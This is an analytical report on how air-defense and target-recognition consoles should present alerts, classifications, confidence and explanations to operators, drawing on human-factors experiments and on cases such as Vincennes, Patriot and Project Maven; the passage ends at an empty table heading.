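Even a well-designed sound becomes a nuisance if alerts arrive faster than a crew can deal with them. An alert queue lists the alerts waiting for a response, so an operator can take them one at a time. Patriot has a similar queue for targets, called the to-be-engaged queue, and the TADMUS prototype showed the age of each alert.

Listing alerts in order of arrival is predictable, but it puts an attack warning behind any routine messages that arrived earlier. Sorting by urgency avoids that delay, although entries can move just as the operator reaches for one. The software could freeze the visible list while the cursor is in it and show new urgent alerts on a separate line above.

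Acknowledging an alert shows only that the operator pressed a button, so it should silence the sound but leave the entry in place until the problem ends or someone records a decision. On the Halifax frigates, a single action removed the alert whether or not anyone had read it.

Grouping alerts saves time when they have the same cause. Four aircraft flying together could produce one entry, "four unknowns, bearing 040". But if one turns toward the ship or sends a friendly reply, it needs its own entry, or the group will hide the most important change.

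The console also has to remove alerts that no longer apply. A message that the data link has failed becomes misleading once the link returns, and the software can replace it with a short record of the outage. Removing all alerts after a fixed time is riskier, because alerts about unresolved threats would disappear too. Spoken warnings in military aircraft sensibly repeat until the crew corrects the problem or silences the message, or until a higher-priority warning replaces it.

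Obermayer and Nugent gave designers of the Multi-Modal Watchstation a decision tree for choosing how strongly each alert should attract attention, and a matrix for matching those levels to sounds and visual signals. With this method, designers have to settle priorities before the console is in use. Otherwise, the designer of each subsystem may give its alerts the loudest tone.

American standards contain similar principles. MIL-STD-1472, the Department of Defense's *Human Engineering*, sets general rules for fitting military equipment to its operators. Newer revisions have replaced Revision F, which dates from 1999. The FAA's *Alarms, audio, and voice communications* (2003), a chapter of the civil aviation agency's design standard, repeats a MIL-STD-1472 rule that equipment nobody regularly monitors needs an audible alarm for malfunctions that could injure people or damage equipment. The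 FAA also calls for a clear indication of an alert's cause and priority.

The frigates' single tone would not meet the requirement on priority. On Vincennes, the repeated message "SELECT WEAPON" indicated that the officer hadn't selected a weapon, but not that he was pressing the wrong button. The rule about unmonitored equipment seems to cover hidden faults like those in the IFF system on USS Gettysburg, since a missing IFF reply can contribute to a fatal mistake.

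### One minute with two queues

Suppose one operator on a cruiser receives eight alerts in 32 seconds and needs eight seconds to read, check and acknowledge each entry in the alert queue. Queue A lists every alert in order of arrival. Queue B ranks alerts by urgency, groups related ones and updates an entry when its condition changes. With either queue, he finishes one entry before starting another.

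| Alert | Arrives | Operator starts it in queue A | Operator starts it in queue B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helicopter due in ten minutes | 0 s | 0 s | 0 s |
| New unknown track 6021 | 4 s | 8 s | 8 s, as one group |
| New unknown track 6022 | 6 s | 16 s | With 6021 |
| New unknown track 6023 | 8 s | 24 s | With 6021 |
| Data link lost | 14 s | 32 s | 16 s |
| Data link restored | 20 s | 40 s | Updates the entry he is reading |
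| Encrypted IFF replies not reaching the screen | 26 s | 48 s | 26 s |
| Track 6021 classified as a possible missile | 32 s | 56 s | 34 s |

In queue A, the operator reaches the missile alert 24 seconds after it arrives. If 6021 is flying at 480 knots, it has come 3.2 nautical miles closer in that time. In queue B, he reaches the alert after two seconds. Most of the time saved comes from grouping and updating, which reduce eight entries to five.

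He also learns about the IFF fault first, so when he sees no reply from 6021, he already knows that the ship may be failing to display one. A queue with the newest alert on top would have brought him to the missile classification at 32 seconds, even sooner than queue B. But he wouldn't have read about the fault until 40 seconds, and for those eight seconds the missing reply would have seemed more suspicious than it was.

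Queue B might do worse with a real crew. The software could group aircraft that don't belong together or rank the IFF fault too low, and real alerts take different amounts of time. If the fault had arrived just after the missile classification, a ranking based only on danger could have left it at the bottom. The software should move a fault up the queue when it affects the evidence for a more urgent alert, or show it within that alert.

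Sending each alert only to people who can act on it would help too. About twenty people worked in the operations room of a Halifax frigate. If each received all eight alerts, the crew would be interrupted about 160 times, and nearly all of those interruptions would go to people who could do nothing about the problem.

### Could an urgent sound make a crew fire too soon?

An insistent alarm could lead an operator to act on a software classification that nobody has checked. A pilot responds to a missile warning by turning and releasing countermeasures, which does little harm if the missile doesn't exist. An operator in a CIC or a Patriot shelter may respond to an alarm by launching a missile that kills a friendly crew.

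The alarm also adds no evidence about the track, because it comes from the same software classification as the symbol and the queue entry. An urgent sound shouldn't make an operator more certain that the classification is correct.

None of the alert experiments tested this danger directly. Russo and Jones's listeners pressed a button sooner for urgent sounds, but they had no decision to make. In Nakashima and Crébolder's test, people classified about 99 percent of contacts correctly with every kind of alert, but the alerts were unrelated to the contacts, so nobody had to decide whether to believe one.

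If a system is set to miss very few hazards, operators can trust it when no alarm sounds, but frequent false alarms tend to make them less willing to act when one does. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, a study of imperfect cockpit alerts, notes that in some air traffic control systems more than half of the collision warnings may be false.

Crews are therefore most likely to obey an alarm too hastily when alarms are rare and training encourages crews to believe them. Both conditions applied to the Patriot crews of 2003. A quieter alarm would put less pressure on such crews, but it would also make a real missile easier to overlook.

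It is better to base the sound's urgency on how little time remains to check a track than on how hostile the software rates it. Suppose one track is almost certainly a missile but is four minutes away, while another has weak evidence against it and is 40 seconds away. The second should have the more urgent sound because the crew has less time to identify it. When the operator acknowledges the alert, the console could hook the track and show its speed, altitude and IFF status, including any fault in the ship's own receiver. The wording of the accompanying text matters too, because "check 6021" and "engage 6021" call for different actions even with the same sound.

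## How should a console show what the machine has concluded?

A console should show the machine's classification, the few readings that count for and against it, and how often such classifications are right. Experiments give each part some support, but none of those described here tested all three together on an air-defense console. In the experiments, people who saw the machine's reasoning accepted more of its correct advice but often caught no more of its mistakes, which is a reason for caution.

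### One track, four formats

Suppose track 7412 is 20 nautical miles from a cruiser, closing at 300 knots and descending through 6,000 feet. It has not answered an IFF challenge. The software classifies it as an anti-ship missile, but it is a friendly jet with a broken transponder. The operator has ten seconds to decide, slightly more than Hawley thought the Patriot crew had before it fired on the Tornado. The table shows four ways to present the software's conclusion, with invented values.

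| Format | What the console shows | What the operator can check in ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Category | "Missile" | Nothing, unless he opens the track's data and knows which number to look for |
| Category with reliability | "Missile. 7 in 10 such labels are right" | Whether the label deserves a closer look, but not what might be wrong with it |
| Category with evidence | "Missile. For: closing, no IFF reply. Against: 300 knots, expected over 500; 6,000 feet, expected under 1,000" | A few readings against their expected values |
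| Recommendation | "Engage 7412" | Whether 7412 is the track he is watching, and whether the rules allow him to fire |

If each reading takes two or three seconds, he can compare three to five of them. In this case the speed alone should make him doubt the label.

A recommendation to fire hides both the evidence and a judgment about how much risk to friendly aircraft is acceptable in order to stop a missile. Somebody has to make that judgment before the software can recommend firing. With the other three formats, which are all status displays, the officer still makes it himself.

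### Status against recommendation

In 1990, Crocoll and Coury compared the two kinds of display in a simulated air-defense task where people identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them. An imperfect computer aid gave one group the aircraft's identity, another group a recommended action, and a third group both. When the aid was right, all three groups benefited about equally. When it was wrong, incorrect recommendations did more harm than incorrect identities. A likely reason is that someone who receives only an identity still has to decide what to do, and may notice in the process that something doesn't fit.

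A recent experiment seems to support showing recommendations. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) had 142 Australian students choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions, weighing travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. In half the missions, the software recommended a vehicle, and it was right 82.5 percent of the time. Students chose correctly in 89 percent of missions with a recommendation, which was better than both the software alone and the 85 percent they achieved without it. Their correct decisions were also faster with a recommendation, taking 16.1 seconds instead of 17.4.

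The two results are compatible because the 89 percent combines missions with right and wrong advice. Suppose students chose correctly in 95 percent of the missions with right advice but only 60 percent of those with wrong advice. Their overall score would still be 89 percent (0.825 × 95 + 0.175 × 60). If, without advice, they would have scored 85 percent on both kinds of mission, the recommendations would have improved the average but raised the error rate from 15 to 40 percent in missions where the software was wrong. An air-defense crew could not accept that trade if the software's mistakes included recommendations to fire on friendly aircraft.

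### Telling people how reliable the aid is

Some infantry identification aids share IFF's main weakness, which is that a missing reply doesn't prove a target hostile. *Combat Identification (15au)*, a summary of Canadian military research (Bryant, 2009), describes a rifle-mounted device that sends a laser query to a transponder on the target's helmet.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, whose work Bryant summarizes, tested whether people use a simulated aid of this kind more sensibly when they know how reliable it is. They recorded how often each person shot enemies and how often he shot friends. From these two rates they calculated sensitivity, which is how well the person told enemies from friends, and response bias, which is how readily he fired. The best response bias depends on the share of enemies, the aid and how serious each kind of mistake is. The researchers compared it with each person's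 actual bias to tell whether he relied on the aid too much or too little.

Participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability. When the researchers told them how reliable it was, they trusted the aid and relied on it appropriately. Crews would probably find it even harder to learn an aid's reliability from experience, because they may go months without finding out whether a classification was right.

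Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson then tested ways to display the aid's reliability. One was a graphic that dimmed and degraded as reliability fell, and another showed reliability as a continuous proportion. The researchers also compared showing reliability as part of the identification signal with showing it separately. According to Bryant, people distinguished enemies from friends better with the degrading graphic, and relied on the aid more appropriately when reliability was part of the identification signal. He does not give the size of either effect.

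These results favor showing reliability on the track's symbol rather than as a percentage in another window. But dimming the symbol would be confusing on a console that already dims less threatening aircraft. An operator could take a faint symbol to mean "probably harmless" when it meant "the computer isn't sure". A broken outline would avoid that confusion, as long as it didn't already stand for "suspect" or "assumed friend".

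### What does "unknown" mean?

The statement that an aid recognizes 80 percent of friends does not tell an operator how likely an "unknown" is to be hostile. That also depends on how many friends and hostiles are in the area. Suppose the aid labels the other 20 percent of friends "unknown", along with every hostile, and there are no neutral aircraft. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that an unknown is hostile:

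*P(hostile | unknown) = h / (h + m(1 − h))*

Here *h* is the share of all tracks that are hostile, and *m* is the share of friends the aid fails to recognize, which is 0.2 in this case. The table applies the rule to 100 tracks in two situations.

| | Friends common | Friends rare |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly aircraft | 90 | 20 |
| Hostile aircraft | 10 | 80 |
| Friends labeled "unknown" | 18 | 4 |
| Hostiles labeled "unknown" | 10 | 80 |
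| Chance that an "unknown" is hostile | 10 of 28, or 36 percent | 80 of 84, or 95 percent |

The aid and the word on the screen are the same in both cases. With this aid, a track labeled "unknown" is more likely to be hostile than friendly only if more than one in six tracks is hostile. If the aid also labeled airliners "unknown", the chance that an unknown track is hostile would be lower still.

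Whether to fire depends on how bad each mistake would be, as well as on the probability. When friends are common, an officer who fired on every unknown would attack 18 friends for every 10 hostiles. On these numbers alone, he could justify that only if he considered missing a hostile at least 1.8 times as bad as shooting down a friend.

A console could compute the probability from the current traffic, but the result would be wrong if the assumed traffic was wrong. Observers on USS Gettysburg thought all friendly aircraft had landed, and under that assumption the formula would have classified every unknown aircraft as hostile. It may be safer to show two counts beside the unknown track, such as "12 friendly aircraft in the air, 10 answering". An officer who sees those counts knows that two friendly aircraft are unaccounted for and can ask the carrier about them.

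### Words, numbers and confidence labels

Aegis officers told Liebhaber and Feher that they did not want threat rated as a number and preferred "high", "medium" and "low". They considered threat a fuzzy judgment and thought a number would make it look more precise than it was. Older research that Liebhaber and Feher reviewed also suggested that people were less biased and took fewer risks when they saw probabilities as graphics.

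The officers' objection applies less to reliability. A threat rating combines a guess about identity with a judgment of danger, but testers can measure the share of missile labels that prove correct. Words also have a drawback, because two people may disagree about where "high" begins.

The choice between words and numbers may matter less than whether people know what the words mean. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, cite work by Bisantz and colleagues in which people's judgments were about as accurate with verbal probabilities as with numerical ones. In their own experiment, 131 students did a similar vehicle task with software that was right in 75 percent of missions. About half of the students also saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers taught them that these words meant 90 and 60 percent,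 which matched how often the software was right at each level.

Students paid attention to the confidence labels. When advice was labeled "highly confident", they accepted 91 percent of the correct advice but rejected only 64 percent of the wrong advice. When it was labeled "somewhat confident", they accepted 87 percent of the correct advice and rejected 74 percent of the wrong advice. The labels did not improve overall performance, because the gain on missions with one kind of advice canceled the loss on missions with the other.

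This is less discouraging for air defense than it seems. Advice that is right 60 percent of the time is better than guessing between two vehicles, so the lower label alone gave students no reason to choose the other one and could only prompt them to check more carefully. In a CIC, a 40 percent chance that a "missile" is something else might justify delaying fire if there was time.

Other studies have had mixed results. Tatasciore and colleagues describe one in which pilots received advice about ice on their aircraft. Those who saw the software's current confidence were less likely to follow bad advice automatically, but many rejected all advice with low confidence, including correct advice. In other experiments, people judged whether a pattern contained more blue or orange dots. Seeing the software's confidence did not help them use its advice better, whether it was shown as a rating, odds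 or a percentage. All of this assumes the stated confidence is accurate, which is hard to guarantee with learned classifiers.

### The cues behind a threat rating

A reliability figure can give an operator reason to doubt a label, but he needs to see the evidence to know which part to doubt. Liebhaber and Feher studied how Navy personnel with an average of three and a half years in Aegis air defense at sea weigh that evidence. Participants looked for different but overlapping sets of cues depending on whether they thought an aircraft was an airliner or a military aircraft. They seemed to consider the most important cues in groups, starting with origin and IFF.

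An operator may give a displayed cue too much or too little weight. A single surprising value among the six main cues could change a person's threat rating. The overall pattern mattered less, and the number of cues someone examined was unrelated to the rating. People also tended to explain away data that didn't fit their first idea, so someone who had already decided that 7412 was a missile might disregard its low speed.

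To deal with this, Liebhaber and Feher proposed a successor to the TADMUS evidence list, a window that would appear when an operator hooked a track. Each cue would have its own row, with the raw reading in the middle. A bar on the left would show how much the reading raised the threat rating, and a bar on the right would show how much it lowered the rating. For 7412, the missing IFF reply would have a bar on the left, and the speed and altitude would have bars on the right.

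The cues would appear in order of importance, as officers expected. That order could influence their judgments, as earlier studies had found with both Navy and Patriot officers. The bars partly compensate for this, since a short bar shows that a cue contributes little even if it is at the top of the list. The window would also list a track's earlier numbers. On USS Vincennes, such a list would have connected 4131 with the dropped number 4474.

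Liebhaber and Feher described the window before anyone had tested it, and they said it still needed a usability study. The bars would also show only how the software had interpreted the readings. If the software received another aircraft's IFF reply, it would draw a long bar that looked convincing but was wrong.

A Canadian experiment suggests that the window should also warn of cues that friends and enemies share. In the simulation Bryant describes, participants decided whether to shoot soldiers based on their appearance and behavior. When a conspicuous feature of enemies could also appear on friends, participants tended to shoot more friends. A missing IFF reply is one such cue when the ship's own equipment is faulty, as it was on Gettysburg.

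### Do explanations expose mistakes?

Supporters of explanations argue that an operator must see the software's reasoning to correct it. If the software has overlooked that track 7412 is far too slow for a missile, displaying the track's speed beside the speed expected of a missile exposes the error. Critics reply that a crew under attack has no time to read reasons. They also worry that a neat list of reasons makes the software look careful, so the operator trusts it more without checking anything.

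Which effect is larger may depend on how easy the machine's conclusion is to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a software security paper that reviews research on people, notes that explanations can increase overreliance on AI but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task alone. Comparing 300 knots with 500 is easy, but checking a score built from dozens of radar measurements would not be.

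Tatasciore and colleagues tested explanations in the same experiment as the confidence labels. In half the missions, students saw only how the software had ranked the importance of travel time, fuel and discovery. In the other half, they also saw a graph of how it had calculated each vehicle's scores. If the software had overlooked a factor such as rain, the symbol for that factor was on the map but missing from the graph, so students could find the mistake by comparing the two.

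| Measure | Little explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 86 percent | 91 percent |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72 percent | 73 percent |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Trust, on a scale of 1 to 5 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

Students decided faster with the full explanation, so the critics were wrong about time in this case. But the explanation didn't make students less likely to follow wrong advice, as its supporters had expected it would. The software gave wrong advice in 25 of every 100 missions, and students followed it in about seven of those 25 with either display. Nearly all the improvement came from accepting correct advice. Students also trusted the software more, although it was no more reliable. If these results carried over to Patriot, a fuller explanation would help crews engage more real missiles but would not save more friendly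 aircraft.

Explanations have helped people reject bad advice in some conditions. An experiment by Gegoff and others, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), varied the amount of explanation and the software's reliability. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, fuller explanations helped people reject wrong advice from the less reliable software but not from the more reliable one. People may stop examining the reasons once they expect the answer to be right. That is a serious problem for air defense, where a classifier may be right for months before it labels a friendly jet a missile. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite a study by Bhaskara and colleagues in which people with fuller explanations rejected less of the wrong advice.

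Gegoff and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the recommendation. Some students saw graphs of the software's calculations, and each student did half the missions with a recommendation and half without. The graphs significantly improved choices only in the missions with a recommendation, where students who saw them were right 91 percent of the time. Without a recommendation, students who saw the graphs were right 86 percent of the time, no better than students who didn't.

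In this experiment, students took an average of 17.8 seconds to make a correct decision with graphs and 14.2 seconds without them. An aircraft flying at 480 knots covers about half a nautical mile in the extra 3.6 seconds. According to the abstract, more information made decisions faster, but this is true only when the more detailed graphs are compared with the less detailed ones.

Students also had to say whether the software's information was accurate. They were right 94 percent of the time without a recommendation and 93 percent with one. Gegoff and colleagues take this as a sign that people examine information more closely when they aren't given a recommendation. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to less than one mission in 60.

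Telling people how well they calibrate their trust does not seem to be an easy remedy. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) reports that such feedback did not make people's use of automated advice more accurate or add to the benefit of explanations. The students in Gegoff's and Tatasciore's experiments learned after every mission whether the software had been right. Air-defense crews rarely get such prompt feedback, so they may be worse at noticing when an explanation is wrong.

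### Deciding before seeing the label

Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the methods that reduce overreliance. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares people from the U.S. Military Academy with the general public, uses this order to study reliance on a decision aid. Participants have seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belongs to their own country or an adversary, and then they see the aid's recommendation.

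Recording both answers lets researchers separate useful reliance from blind reliance. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of alerts about intrusions into drone systems, uses measures that distinguish people who drop a wrong answer for correct advice from people who drop a correct answer for wrong advice. An overall accuracy score can hide the second group, which is more worrying in air defense.

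The console normally shows the software's label as soon as a track appears, so it would be hard to make every operator classify the track himself first. But one of the two consoles in a Patriot shelter could show a new track's speed, altitude and path and hide the software's classification until the operator had entered his own. His answer would be a partly independent check on the software, although both would depend on the same radar data. The delay would be acceptable only if there were enough time before the missile arrived.

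### Consent, veto and preselected options

A console can also favor a decision by making it the default when the operator does nothing. Patriot's semiautomatic mode uses a consent rule, under which the weapon fires only if the operator approves, while its automatic mode uses a veto rule, under which the weapon fires unless he stops it.

Suppose the software labels 100 tracks as missiles over a campaign, and 30 of them are friendly aircraft. The operator checks 80 tracks and judges all of them correctly, but runs out of time on the other 20, of which 14 are missiles and six are friends. With the same display and the same operator skill, the outcome for those 20 depends on the firing rule. Under a consent rule, the battery spares the six friends but doesn't fire on the 14 missiles, while under a veto rule it fires on all 20.

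The rule therefore affects how much explanation a crew can safely take the time to read. If reading the evidence takes four seconds longer, more tracks will reach the deadline unchecked. The system holds fire on those tracks under a consent rule, which may let a missile through, and fires on them under a veto rule, which may kill a friendly crew. A system could use a veto for ballistic missiles, which leave little time, and consent for tracks that resemble aircraft. But software that mistook an aircraft for a ballistic missile would also apply the wrong rule to it.

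Preselection is a weaker kind of default, in which the console highlights one choice but the operator still has to act. Gegoff and colleagues outlined the recommended vehicle in yellow and made it larger than the other. Tatasciore and colleagues always called the recommended vehicle "Plan A". The results of both studies may therefore reflect this emphasis as well as the advice. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving the same recommendation in plain text beside two options of equal size.

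On an air-defense console, software that automatically hooked the highest-ranked target would leave the operator one press of ENGAGE away from a launch. A safer design would preselect a harmless action, such as opening the track's evidence, and require a separate choice to engage. A U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory study of 17 military aviators concluded that people may rely on automation more appropriately if they keep control of it and the system prompts them according to their workload. This offers only limited support for prompting operators rather than deciding for them, because the aviators used automation for simulated flight tasks and none had to approve or stop a launch.

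## Do these lessons hold for machine-learning target recognition?

Many of these lessons hold, because a box around a truck in a drone video does not show the evidence for it, much as the missile symbol on a Patriot console did not. But the operator can usually look at the picture inside the box, while an air-defense crew rarely sees the aircraft. Machine-learning software also makes less predictable mistakes, and there is little public evidence of how often military users catch them.

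### What the software adds to a picture

Aided target recognition is software that marks or labels likely targets in sensor images for a person to check. Its developers don't write rules for what a tank looks like. They train the software on thousands of labeled pictures, and it then scores each part of a new image for how likely it is to contain a target. The console can show the result in several ways:

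- A **box or highlight** shows where the software found something.
- A **class label**, such as "truck" or "launcher", shows what it took the object to be.
- A **confidence score**, such as 0.83, gives the software's estimate that the label is right.
- A **ranked list** puts the detections, or the possible responses to them, in order.

Software that is very accurate on small image patches can still draw many wrong boxes on a whole image. Kneusel and Mozer (2016), in *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, trained a neural network to find McDonald's restaurants in satellite photographs. In tests on small patches, it recognized 88.6 percent of those with a restaurant and correctly dismissed 99.5 percent of those without one. But a whole photograph has many places where the network can make a mistake. It drew an average of six boxes per photograph, and no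 photograph contained more than one restaurant, so at least five boxes in six were wrong.

Errors are also harder to foresee than on a radar console. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad, but an engineer could read them and predict that an aircraft descending toward the battery might meet them. A trained network has no such list, and it may have learned to depend on the background. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on the Pentagon's Project Maven, reports that models that succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan dropped to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. Snow in Ukraine and Russian tanks that had lost their turrets also caused trouble.

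Users sometimes notice such a drop. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes soldiers who saw an algorithm perform worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. Their program was built around regular exercises with practice targets, where people can find out what was really there. In combat, nobody may ever check a building that the software did not mark.

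### How much is a confidence score worth?

A confidence score is well calibrated if the software is right as often as the score implies. Of all the labels with a score of 0.9, nine in ten should be correct. Calibration error measures how far the scores are from this ideal. A common version sorts the detections into groups with similar scores and averages the gaps:

*E = Σ (nᵢ / N) × |cᵢ − aᵢ|*

Here *N* is the total number of detections, *nᵢ* is the number in group *i*, *cᵢ* is the group's average confidence, and *aᵢ* is the share of its labels that are correct. The table applies the formula to 100 invented detections.

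| Average confidence | Detections | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 40 | 32 | 80 percent | 15 points |
| 75 percent | 40 | 26 | 65 percent | 10 points |
| 55 percent | 20 | 12 | 60 percent | 5 points |

The calibration error is 0.4 × 15 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 11 percentage points. This average understates the error in the most dangerous group, the detections scored at 95 percent. An officer who approves only those 40 detections expects two to be wrong, but eight are.

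A small calibration error does not guarantee that the scores are useful. Software that gave every box a score of 70 percent, and was right 70 percent of the time, would have no calibration error, but its scores could not help anyone decide which boxes to check first.

Calibration also holds only in conditions like those of the test. Suppose the success rates in Manson's book are the shares of detections that were correct. A console that showed "70 percent" beside every detection would then have been correctly calibrated in Afghanistan but 40 points too high in the Philippines.

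A cutoff can mislead users even when the console shows no number. The restaurant finder drew a red box only where its score was at least 0.5, which a user could reasonably take to mean an even chance or better, but at most one box in six was right. Kneusel and Mozer had smoothed the scores across neighboring parts of the image, so they were no longer strictly probabilities, and a user would not know that from the display.

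### Does a box hide what is outside it?

Researchers studied this question long before the current software existed. In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), Yeh and Wickens had 16 military personnel fly a simulated drone and search for camouflaged targets. The display pointed out some of the targets, and its cues were right either every time or 75 percent of the time. Yeh's dissertation on the same problem, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (2000), found that cues helped people detect expected targets but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. People noticed more of the unexpected targets when the cues were only partly reliable.

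Improving a target-recognition aid could make its users worse at noticing things it was never trained to find. A drone operator who has learned to trust the boxes the aid draws around trucks may not see an ambulance parked behind a truck if the aid hasn't marked it.

Radiologists have had similar trouble with software that circles possible tumors. In one study that Kneusel and Mozer review, a program that found 90 percent of the tumors and drew one false mark for every two images improved radiologists' performance. Less accurate programs made it worse, mainly because radiologists missed more of the unmarked tumors. In another study, a mark in the wrong place led to twice as many misses as no mark. Marks also impaired performance when they appeared with the image, but had little effect when they appeared after the radiologist's first reading.

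Kneusel and Mozer proposed soft highlighting as a remedy. The software tints the image red, more strongly where its confidence is higher, instead of drawing boxes. They tested this in seven experiments, four with grids of handwritten digits and three with the satellite photographs. The table gives results from the last two, each with 90 people recruited online.

| Measure | No marks | Boxes | Soft highlights |
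|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants found, with a buzzer after each wrong click | 43.9 percent | 62.8 percent | 70.7 percent |
| Restaurants found, with no feedback before the final answer | 18 percent | 29 percent | 34 percent |
| Time to give up on a photograph without a restaurant (first experiment) | 9.4 seconds | 9.6 seconds | 11.3 seconds |

Soft highlights did better partly because restaurants with low scores still received a faint tint, while those below the cutoff got no box. Unlike in the medical studies, boxes did not make people miss more of the unmarked targets than they did without any marks. But both kinds of mark led people to report restaurants in more of the photographs that contained no restaurants. In a military search, this kind of error could lead to a civilian building being nominated as a target.

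The advantage of soft highlights over boxes was also less certain than it appears in the table. The difference was borderline (p = 0.057) when the researchers combined hits and false reports into one measure of how well each person told restaurants from other places. The participants were untrained and searched still pictures with no time limit.

The U.S. Army got a less encouraging result with soldiers and moving figures. *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022) describes a test in which 40 soldiers in virtual-reality headsets guarded a checkpoint. In each trial, a figure in camouflage walked toward them among civilians, and they had to decide from the camouflage pattern whether to shoot or let the figure pass. They also had to report civilians who appeared in nearby windows. The approaching figure had a yellow box, a soft yellow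 glow or no mark. The software also wrongly marked a third of the civilians, so three or four false marks were usually in view.

Neither mark significantly changed how often soldiers confused friend and enemy. The soldiers decided when the figure was 25 meters away with the box, 27.3 with the glow and 27.7 with no mark. They were more frustrated with the glow than with no mark (45 against 36 on a standard workload questionnaire), and several said it hurt their eyes. The glow's grainy texture, which the researchers added to imitate current headsets, may have caused the discomfort.

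This test does not settle the argument over soft highlighting. The glow was equally strong whatever the software's confidence, so it lacked the feature that had helped in the satellite photographs. The figure could also appear in only four places, so soldiers needed little help finding it. The more worrying result, which was unrelated to the marks, was that soldiers misjudged 31 percent of the friendly figures and 15 percent of the enemies. Marks that only show where to look cannot correct those errors.

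### Adding a label and its uncertainty

A label that marks a person as a threat helps a soldier more than a plain box does, but a wrong label can do more harm. Gardony, Whitig and Okano tested simulated threat labels in virtual reality, each shown with an estimate of the software's uncertainty. They were concerned that people often misread graphics that show probability. When targets were far away and hard to make out, participants seemed to rely more on the labels. This is sensible if the software has a better sensor than the person. If it works from the same blurred image, people rely on it most when it is also likely to be least accurate.

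Imperfect cues can be persuasive even in a simple task. In *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), 56 people searched a room for one object among 48, guided by headset cues that were occasionally wrong. The cues made the search faster and more accurate, but people sometimes followed the wrong ones. Graybeal, then an engineering psychologist at an Army research center, found that cues helped soldiers substantially in visual search, but less so when the positions were imprecise. On a crowded street, a box drawn a few meters off may surround the wrong vehicle.

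The recent experiments on confidence labels and explanations, in which students chose between uncrewed vehicles, did not use images. Their main result, that fuller explanations mostly led students to accept more of the correct advice, may still apply. Explanations of image labels could work less well because they are harder to check than a speed or an altitude. A typical one highlights the pixels that most influenced the label. This can expose an obvious mistake, such as a label based on the trees, but it doesn't show why those pixels indicate a launcher.

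### What users of Maven see

Project Maven began in 2017 as a program to label drone imagery. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that, a week into its first combat trials, the software identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80 percent accuracy. The program's main product is now the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. A Pentagon official put the number of users above 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October 2026 the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

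*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research organization CSIS, is the fullest public description of the system and relies partly on unpublished Palantir documents. The system combines many sources of data on one map. It draws yellow boxes around potential targets in live video from drones and satellites, and people can review and correct its labels. According to *Project Maven*, an online encyclopedia article, blue boxes mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. The published descriptions do not mention a confidence score beside each box, though the system may have one.

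In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detected target and compares the aircraft or weapons that could strike it by time, distance and fuel. Software can rank these options. The user then orders the strike and watches the result on video. The yellow box around the target is a status display, and the ranked list is a recommendation display. The list recommends how to strike rather than whether to, but seeing ready options could still lead a user to choose one without checking what is in the box.

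Probasco describes a longer process, in which the software highlights images for intelligence analysts, and a request then goes to the people who choose targets and on to the firing units. The demonstrations may leave out these approvals. Neither account explains what the approving officer sees. An officer who gets the original image can judge the label himself, but one who gets only a target type and coordinates is in much the same position as the captain of USS Vincennes, who heard altitudes that he did not check.

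Palantir claims that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve targets, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report published by Newsmax. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of U.S. Central Command, has also said that humans will always make the final decision, in a statement quoted by CSET, a Georgetown University research center. Neither statement establishes how much the person deciding can check in the time available.

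Operators could have very little time to judge each target. According to Probasco, about 20 people using Maven in exercises matched the performance of a 2003 targeting cell with more than 2,000. Army leaders hope that units will eventually choose or dismiss 1,000 targets in an hour. At that rate, 20 people would have 72 seconds per target if only one person handled each, or 36 seconds each if a second person checked every decision. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the process behind commanders' decisions now moves so fast that the ability to verify or cross-check is eroding.

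Language models add another layer between the user and the image. Defense One (2026) describes Anthropic's Claude as an interface that coordinates Maven's other software and does not directly recommend targets. CSIS cites a former Maven technology chief who said language models can find patterns in thousands of detections and help analysts develop courses of action, which is closer to a recommendation. A sentence such as "three launchers arrived overnight" could combine one certain detection with two doubtful ones, and the reader could not tell them apart.

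Most published results for the Maven Smart System concern speed and staffing. The accuracy figures for Maven's models come from the first combat trials and from Manson's book, and none of these accounts reports how often users accept a wrong box. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, has no Maven entry among its Department-wide and Army programs, though it covers the modernization of Aegis and the Army's integrated air and missile defense program, which includes the new command system for Patriot. Maven may still have been tested, since the results could be classified. In *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*, the U.S. Army describes a standard eight-hour operator course that was still in development in 2026.

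### Old problems in a new picture

| Problem | Radar consoles | Image recognition |
|---|---|---|
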